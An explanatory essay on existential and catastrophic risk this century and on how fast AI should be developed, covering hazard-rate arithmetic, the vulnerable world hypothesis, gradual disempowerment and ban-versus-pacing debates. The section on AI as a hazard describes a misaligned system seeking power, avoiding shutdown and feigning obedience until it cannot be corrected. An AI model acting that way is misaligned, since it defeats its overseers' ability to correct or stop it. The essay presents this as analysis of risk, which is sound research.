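# Whether civilisation can survive the century's catastrophic risks, and how fast AI should be deployed

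## What surviving the century means and how the risk is counted

Scholars of existential risk study how humanity could end or permanently lose its prospects, and try to estimate how likely that is. The field first focused on nuclear weapons and now also covers engineered pandemics, climate change and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). AI has given the subject practical importance, because companies and governments are deciding how fast to build and release systems that might increase or reduce the danger. The dispute over how likely civilisation is to survive this century has therefore become tied to the dispute over whether, given those odds, people should develop and deploy AI quickly, slowly or not at all. Much of the disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use "survive", "risk" and "slow down" in different senses.

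### Four ways of not surviving

In the simplest case, humans go extinct. People might also survive a collapse of civilisation but never rebuild it, or they might rebuild it after decades or many centuries. Or civilisation might continue while people permanently lose their freedom or their control over it, to a totalitarian regime or to misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend).

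An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia along with extinction, but excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity (many writers set the threshold at 10 percent) but leaves recovery possible.

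The line between the two terms depends on permanence, not on the number of dead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew it when he introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons doesn't meet that definition, nor does a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Bostrom calls such events endurable, but adds that he does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide is then by definition not an existential risk, because it strikes a people and not the whole species. That reading is correct, but it does damage only if readers take "not existential" to mean "not serious", which is an easy mistake to make.

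Whether humanity would survive a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of people depends on what survival means. The species would survive, but the present civilisation would not. If survival means avoiding existential catastrophe, nobody could tell at first, because the answer would depend on what the remaining 80 million or so people and their descendants managed to rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit used this case in 1984, in a passage that *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reproduces. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would forfeit all of that time.

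Parfit's judgment depends on the survivors recovering. Bostrom expects that they eventually would, even after a complete collapse, and thinks a plausible account of permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave one such account, in which a catastrophe both brings down civilisation and ruins the environment.

Suppose, though, that the survivors of a collapse have one chance in ten of rebuilding. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys two kinds of definition that could classify this case differently. An ex ante definition judges by the prospects at the time, so the collapse could already be an existential catastrophe because most of what the future promised has gone, whereas an ex post definition judges by how things turn out, so it is one only if the rebuilding fails. Anyone adding up probabilities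 has to choose between them, because an ex ante count could include the whole chance of such a collapse, while an ex post count would include nine tenths of it. Others avoid the difficulty by counting only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's website uses the term for threats to the existence of the entire species, which is narrower than Bostrom's usage.

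AI also raises the question of who counts as humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on this among people who discuss human extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, and he says it need not be a catastrophe if people changed themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Taken literally, his definition allows for machines to replace people without an existential catastrophe, even though humans would be extinct in the ordinary sense.

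Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. People in such a world might be safe and comfortable. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if it saved everyone's life.

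### From a yearly rate to a century

The hazard rate is the chance per year (or per month) that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. If the total is H, the probability of a catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, H over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. At 0.2 percent a year, H is 0.2 and the probability is about 18 percent. Both results are a little below the 10 and 20 percent that simple multiplication gives, because each year's risk applies only if civilisation has survived the years before it. A logarithm converts a century's risk back to an annual rate. If the risk is one in six, e^(−H) is 5/6, so H is −ln(5/6), or roughly 0.18. Spread evenly over the century, that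 is about 0.18 percent a year.

The century's risk depends only on the total of the yearly risks. Ten years at 2 percent a year followed by ninety years at zero give the same 18 percent as a hundred years at 0.2 percent a year. Someone who puts the century's risk at 18 percent could therefore mean a steady danger or one very bad decade, and the two call for quite different policies.

Low annual risks also add up if they continue indefinitely. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 percent, and of surviving ten thousand, about 1 in 22,000. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that survival over an unlimited future is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. This is why the hypothesis that the present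 is a temporary "time of perils" attracts interest.

These rates are degrees of belief, since there are no past human extinctions to count. Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic bomb test. At the time there was some concern that the explosion might set off a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. Likewise, developers who cannot yet tell whether a capable AI system is safe would be taking a risk by deploying it, even if it is in fact harmless.

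### State risk and step risk

The danger of igniting the atmosphere came from a single event, but nuclear arsenals pose a danger for as long as they exist. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as Ord tells it, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack with depth charges ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their consent would have been enough on any of the group's three other submarines, but this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Each year that arsenals stay on alert is another year in which a similar incident could end with a nuclear weapon being used.

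A state risk, like that of the arsenals, grows the longer people stay in a dangerous condition. People face a step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, once, when they go through a particular change, however long that change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives the creation of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

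Slowing down affects the two kinds of risk differently. Each extra year with nuclear arsenals adds to the state risk. Postponing the first atomic test by a year would not have changed the chance of disaster unless the physicists had used the year to check their calculations. Both effects apply to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the extra time that a delay gives for making AI safer against the longer exposure to every other risk.

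Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between creating a far more capable AI now and waiting. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, that creating the AI has a 10 percent chance of doing so, and that an AI which turned out well would end the other dangers. Creating it now gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Waiting ten years adds about 1 percent risk from the other dangers, so the delay leaves the chance of survival unchanged if safety work in that decade cuts the AI risk from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent. Waiting raises the chance of survival to about 94 percent if the work cuts the AI risk to 5 percent, but lowers it to about 89 percent if the decade brings no safety gain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a model by Binder (2021) that turns this into a rule, which is to wait until the proportional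 rate at which safety improves has dropped to the background hazard rate.

The example depends on a successful AI ending the other dangers. If it left the arsenals as they were, the world would face the same state risk whether AI came early or late, so delay would not increase that risk. People who weigh the two risks differently also reach different conclusions about speed. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it, and this was a large part of why he thought rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

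Stopping development has different effects from slowing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a complete halt is safest if all the danger lies in making new things. But if the danger lies in the present state of technology, a permanent halt makes eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate never falls. They add that speed can change the size of a step risk, since several risky developments at once may be more or less dangerous than the same developments one after another.

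### What "slow down" can refer to

Development means building a more capable system, deployment means making it available for use, and adoption means people and firms using it. The three can move at very different speeds. A company can develop a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and not release it. A hospital can ignore a model that its rivals have used for a year.

In his 2026 argument, Bostrom separates the time until a system is technically ready from the pause before its release. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop quickly and then hold the system back briefly, mostly for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. As Bostrom reports, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure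 behind it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Pacing, a middle position, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping altogether.

Which kind of slowdown would help depends on where the harm arises. Delaying a system's release does not stop it from escaping its developers' control during testing. The risk that criminals will use a model to make weapons depends on who can get hold of it, whether through deployment or theft. Most benefits come only after adoption. For example, a drug that an AI system designs in a week saves nobody until doctors prescribe it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that faster technological progress usually favours long-run survival, but they say their result gives no argument against regulating how people use risky technologies.

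### How AI became the centre of the question

The question took its modern form with nuclear weapons. Ord recalls in *The Precipice* that Cold War philosophers discussed it as "nuclear ethics", and that the discussion faded when the Cold War ended. By then Parfit had made the best-known moral argument about it. The astronomer Carl Sagan famously described a passing time of perils in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), and the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), looked well beyond nuclear war to disease, biotechnology and physics experiments.

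Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. It ranked fourth in a rough order of likelihood, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. By 2020 Ord was writing that biotechnology and advanced AI might pose much greater risks in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change. There were public calls to pause AI development in 2023. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The people who had worried longest about these risks no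 longer agreed on what to do. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* attacked both Bostrom's 2026 paper and one by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as arguments for acceleration, a position he called "abhorrent".

Some argue that dangers are accumulating because humanity's power to destroy is growing faster than its ability to manage that power, and that AI makes this worse. Defenders of faster progress answer that moving slowly through a dangerous period prolongs the danger. A third group argues that the lives AI could save or improve are worth a considerable risk of catastrophe. Sceptics think the estimates on all sides are too weak to base policy on. Advocates of precaution say that when the possible harm is this grave, governments and companies should act before anyone has settled the probabilities.

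## The case that dangers are accumulating and AI adds to them

People who think dangers are accumulating need not believe that any particular disaster is close. Their argument concerns a trend:

1. Technology keeps giving people new ways to destroy civilisation.
2. People seldom get rid of the old ways.
3. The number of people able to use them grows.
4. Defences and institutions adapt more slowly than the dangers do.
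5. So the hazard rate rises, unless something changes.

In this argument, AI is both a new danger and something that makes older dangers grow faster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces the worry with Carl Sagan's warning against accumulating "only power and not wisdom".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every decade brings one new danger with a 0.02 percent chance per year of ending civilisation. If none ever goes away, the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent in the first century and, if civilisation survives the first, about 27 percent in the second. If each danger fades after twenty years, the probability stays just under 4 percent in both centuries. New dangers arrive equally fast in the two cases, so most of the difference comes from how long they last.

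### What each premise needs

The claim about new dangers rests on few cases. Nuclear weapons first gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens are the most likely second example. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, except perhaps local societies such as Easter Island's. He thinks invention has so far been overwhelmingly good for people, and attributes the lack of such destruction to luck. This record is weak evidence of safety, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would have no survivors to observe it.

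People do sometimes remove old dangers. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons have been harder to remove. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted that the threat of annihilation was real and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The premise that dangers are accumulating requires only that people remove old dangers more slowly than they create new ones.

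Having more people with destructive skills increases the danger only if some of them want to cause a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number by orders of magnitude. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. At a rate of one in a million, a group of 30,000 would contain 0.03 such people on average, and a group of 30 million would contain 30. This calculation assumes that trained biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass murder, which may be too pessimistic. It also assumes that skill is all an attacker lacks.

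Some groups do want to cause mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, sought both nuclear and biological weapons, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Nuclear weapons fit the premise badly, since fissile material is hard to make, only nine states have the weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group ever has. The premise holds best for weapons where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

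Whether defences lag behind dangers varies by field. In biology they plausibly do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans and about half of Europeans within 100 days of being detected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The evidence is more mixed in computer security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Google used AI to find a bug in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and patched it before release. But such tools help only if companies invest in defence, the paper adds, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that many organisations struggle with even basic security. On institutions, one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),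 a survey of 272 experts, gives the opinion that AI capabilities and the spread of open models will outpace testing and governance if nothing changes. Some of the lag comes from spending choices, which people could change.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's own argument doesn't require dangers to accumulate, because a single sufficiently bad invention is enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

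Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing the gravest crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is roughly a global catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it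 is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy destruction (type 1).** Imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each destroy a city. The easier the weapon, the less destructive it needs to be to count. A nuclear device that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions would.
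- **Incentives for the powerful (type 2a).** If each superpower could destroy the other's arsenal by striking first, fear alone could start a war that neither wanted.
- **Incentives for everyone (type 2b).** If emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, ordinary economic activity would add up to devastation, though each person's contribution was tiny.
- **Hidden hazards (type 0).** Scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A similar mistake about a worse technology could destroy civilisation even if everyone had agreed to proceed.

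Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping all technological development is hardly realistic, and he thinks it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little if mass destruction became easy. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether the next weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and in the worst case a single willing user is enough. He has more hope for very effective preventive policing and strong global governance, which together could deal with most vulnerabilities.

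Bostrom describes a deliberately uncomfortable form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. This would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conventional. A captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread in days.

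He does not say whether the remedies are worth these dangers. The comparison is difficult because his definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas permanent totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think his remedies worse than the devastation they are meant to prevent.

### AI as a hazard of its own

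Misaligned AI could be a black ball. The usual account of how it would cause catastrophe begins with companies wanting AI workers that pursue long-term goals, because such workers are useful. Training may instil a flawed version of the intended goal, which the system then pursues to extremes, or the goal may drift as circumstances change. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gain power, avoid being shut down and appear obedient until people could no longer stop it or correct the mistake.

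In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that millions of human-level systems could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons, so the chain doesn't require a system far more intelligent than any human. It does require the wrong goal to conflict with human interests. A system whose only goal was to do obscure mathematics might leave people alone, but the philosophers doubt that this would protect anyone for long, because AI companies would then build systems they could use.

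Competition makes each step harder to stop. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. These incentives would make accidental harm likely.

### AI as a multiplier of other hazards

AI can also make existing dangers worse while doing exactly what its users ask. In biology, an assistant with expert knowledge could guide someone through work that used to need a trained team. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months, which makes the materials easier to get, and a contagious pathogen needs to be released only once. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the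 nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have had to make and spread the substances, so the experiment is evidence that AI can help design chemical weapons, but little evidence that it can help with the later steps.

AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems in minutes rather than weeks. Defenders can use the same tools, but attackers gain whenever hospitals, power companies or governments are slow to fix the weaknesses these tools find.

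AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by weakening deterrence. During the Cold War, strategists widely believed that a first strike could not destroy the other side's missile submarines, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. They may have been wrong. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that American forces had at one time known exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Better sensors, drones and data processing could make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, and Bostrom noted in 2019 that such advances were already threatening deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the winner of an AI race could gain a military advantage decisive even against nuclear deterrents, partly through better missile defence. A rival that expected to lose its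 deterrent would have a reason to attack first, even if it was wrong about what the technology could do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an early lead in AI could compound and change the balance of power quickly, which would give rivals less time to agree on limits.

This route depends less than the previous one on whether misalignment is solved. A perfectly obedient system would still help a terrorist who got hold of it, or a general planning a first strike.

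### The slow erosion of human influence

A third route requires neither a rogue system nor a malicious user. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so production roughly follows what people want. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output.

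If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. Income then shifts from workers to the owners of AI, or in effect to the AI systems themselves. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, and automated police and soldiers cannot refuse orders the way human ones can. Culture may change too, because AI systems could keep spreading ideas that would once have died out with the people they ruined.

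The obvious objection is that people would use one institution to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and ignore everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

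Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich or even grow richer but lose their influence over where society goes. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says such a catastrophe requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back, and that depending on AI does not by itself produce that result.

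*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AI alone. If those teams win while producing work that fits human values less well, values could begin to drift long before AI replaces anyone. Whether the drift would continue to completion is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters because a process that takes decades gives people time to notice and interrupt it, provided they still have the power to do so.

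### Ban, pause or pacing

People who accept most of this still disagree about the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban because they think everyone will die if any developer builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. On that view, one careful company or country stopping alone does no good. Their proposed ban would also cover research into algorithms, because better algorithms would let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power.

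Cappelen and colleagues consider what would make such a ban last. The chips for training large models are scarce and very hard to make, so governments could monitor them. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also help. But the line between permitted and forbidden AI would be unclear, and every government and company would be tempted to cross it while others held back. People also don't agree that the danger exists. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei, who said in an interview that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

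An accident could change that, as the Hindenburg disaster did for airships, although cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030 might also prevent the ban that would have saved humanity in 2040. They recommend preparing to turn any accidents that occur into support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm and any given one might not lead to a ban.

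A pause until developers have shown that a system is safe makes sense to someone who thinks the safety problem can be solved but hasn't been yet. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of 1945 had found a 1 percent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. A ten-year delay would have been easy to justify if they had not also feared a German bomb. The case for a pause therefore depends on rivals pausing too, and on agreement about what would show that a system is safe.

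Others, including Amodei in a September 2026 essay, favour pacing. One rationale is what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first or soon after. Even a little extra time then helps. But he warns that this approach does not solve dangers for which protection remains much harder than attack.

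None of these remedies is well suited to gradual disempowerment. Even if developers could show that every system does what its owner wants, people could still lose their influence, because the owners would be responding to the same incentives. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's control over institutions, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

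### Four ways the argument could fail

Most objections to the AI part of the argument attack a particular disaster story as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. They reduce the case for extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Either premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

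- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so the argument for doom needs all four to fail. The paper also uses this structure to question optimists, because each story has a difficulty. A scientific barrier seems less likely given the money and talent going into AI and its record of steady improvement. Bans are hard to achieve while developers are racing each other, and AI with otherwise harmless goals could still compete with people for resources. Oversight may be the hardest to sustain, since it has to work almost perfectly for a very long time through fallible people and shutdown switches, and new capabilities will sometimes arrive before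 the methods for controlling them.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Their illustrative profiles show how much the estimate varies. Each middle column gives the chance that a safeguard works if those to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Scientific barrier | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
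| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper rejects the strong optimist's figures and concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, perhaps at least 5 percent, but it does not say which row is right or how likely each story is. Someone who gives the first two stories a combined chance of 80 percent must give the other two a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the risk at 5 percent or less.

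That 5 percent covers a few thousand years, so it is a poor guide to the risk this century unless the danger comes early. It includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world where AI holds political control and people keep their personal freedom. The result also depends on the number of safeguards. If a fifth safeguard had a 50 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent would fall to about 3 percent. The risk would be higher if the safeguards tended to fail together. A race intense enough to defeat a ban would probably also leave less time for alignment and oversight, and someone who enters 50 percent for every safeguard has not allowed for that.

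## The case that faster progress makes survival more likely

Some people who want faster progress care about survival as much as anyone who wants to slow down. They accept that technology creates grave dangers, but think delay makes matters worse by keeping civilisation in danger for longer. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article for the magazine Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He based the article on a mathematical model from his 2020 paper. He and Trammell have since developed a newer version of the model and identified several conditions under which the argument fails.

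### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world where the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. That level covers everything people know how to do, so it includes vaccines as well as engineered pathogens. The probability of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

S = e^(−∫δ dt)

where the integral is the cumulative risk over all future time. If technology keeps advancing, civilisation passes through each level exactly once, so one can add up the same total level by level instead of year by year:

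∫δ dt = ∫ [δ(A) / s(A)] dA

Here s(A) is the speed at which technology advances at level A. Dividing the risk per year by s(A) gives the risk per unit of progress.

Suppose civilisation has to pass through five levels of technology before it reaches safety, with invented hazard rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 percent a year. At twenty years per level, the cumulative hazard is 0.20 and the probability of catastrophe is about 18 percent. At ten years per level, the probability is about 9.5 percent. Faster progress lowers the risk because people face each danger for half as long, though they would see the hazard rate climb twice as steeply and might well conclude that the speed was endangering them.

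A temporary acceleration makes survival more likely only if cumulative risk is finite. If higher levels of technology never become safe enough, catastrophe will eventually happen with or without the acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite cumulative risk finite. For example, if the hazard rate halves whenever technology doubles, survival is impossible when technology grows by the same amount each year but possible when it grows by the same percentage.

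Permanent stagnation also makes the total infinite, however small δ is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster. This result is about permanent stagnation, and a temporary pause could be worth the added risk if it achieved something.

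The argument also concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, rather than whether one happens this century. Suppose the risk of catastrophe will be 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, then 0.5 percent a year for a hundred years, then zero. Jumping ahead ten years skips ten of the safer years, which lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 42.3 to 41.7 percent. But it also puts ten more years of the higher risk into the next hundred, raising the probability over that period from about 26 to 29 percent. Someone who wants civilisation to last indefinitely should welcome the jump, but it might not appeal to those concerned with people alive now.

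### Why wealth might buy safety

The argument so far gives no reason to think that higher levels of technology are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology has raised the hazard rate throughout history, speeding it up in the hope that the trend will reverse looks naive. They therefore add to their model a government, or "planner", that can give up consumption for safety.

In their second model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share x of it. They sacrifice the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

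δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α is positive, so better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent β is larger than α, which means that a richer society can lower its risk without becoming poorer than it was before. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, but halving x divides it by four. If technology doubles and people keep consuming what they did before, the hazard rate therefore halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

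The planner weighs present consumption against the value of surviving to enjoy the future. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them and the future they would lose is less valuable, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution first grows with national income and later declines. The planner need not care much about distant generations, since getting richer has roughly the same effect on safety policy as becoming more patient.

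*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the appeal of Aschenbrenner's 2020 model in similar terms. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. In the later model, merely expecting faster growth can also help, because it makes the future more valuable and so justifies more safety spending now.

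Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on a parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling adds less than the one before. Otherwise, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never reduces the hazard rate fast enough. Macroeconomists commonly estimate that γ is between 1 and 2, but they infer this from how people save and take ordinary risks, not from how societies respond to the possibility of extinction.

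Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent today. In the simulation, the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

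Their formula also implies that the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so roughly nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. The dangerous period in this simulation lasts for centuries, and it ends only if growth is fast enough. With the same values for γ, α and β, catastrophe would be certain even if technology grew in proportion to the fourth power of time.

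### Thorstad's objection to the time of perils

This case depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that its supporters have mostly asserted it rather than argued for it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has lacked a strong defence. If the hypothesis is false, there may be no safe future for faster progress to bring forward.

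In *Summary*, Harris (2023) sets out Thorstad's replies to three arguments for the hypothesis. One argument is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad doubts that greater coordination or patience would be enough, since some countries already contain about 15 percent of the world's population and governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. Another argument is that settling other planets will protect humanity. Thorstad replies that this would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, two of the most worrying dangers.

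He thinks the Kuznets curve is the best of the three, but he has three objections to the 2020 version. That model tied risk to consumption, although the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. It assumed that more work on safety would reduce the risk enough. And real governments may not choose the best policy.

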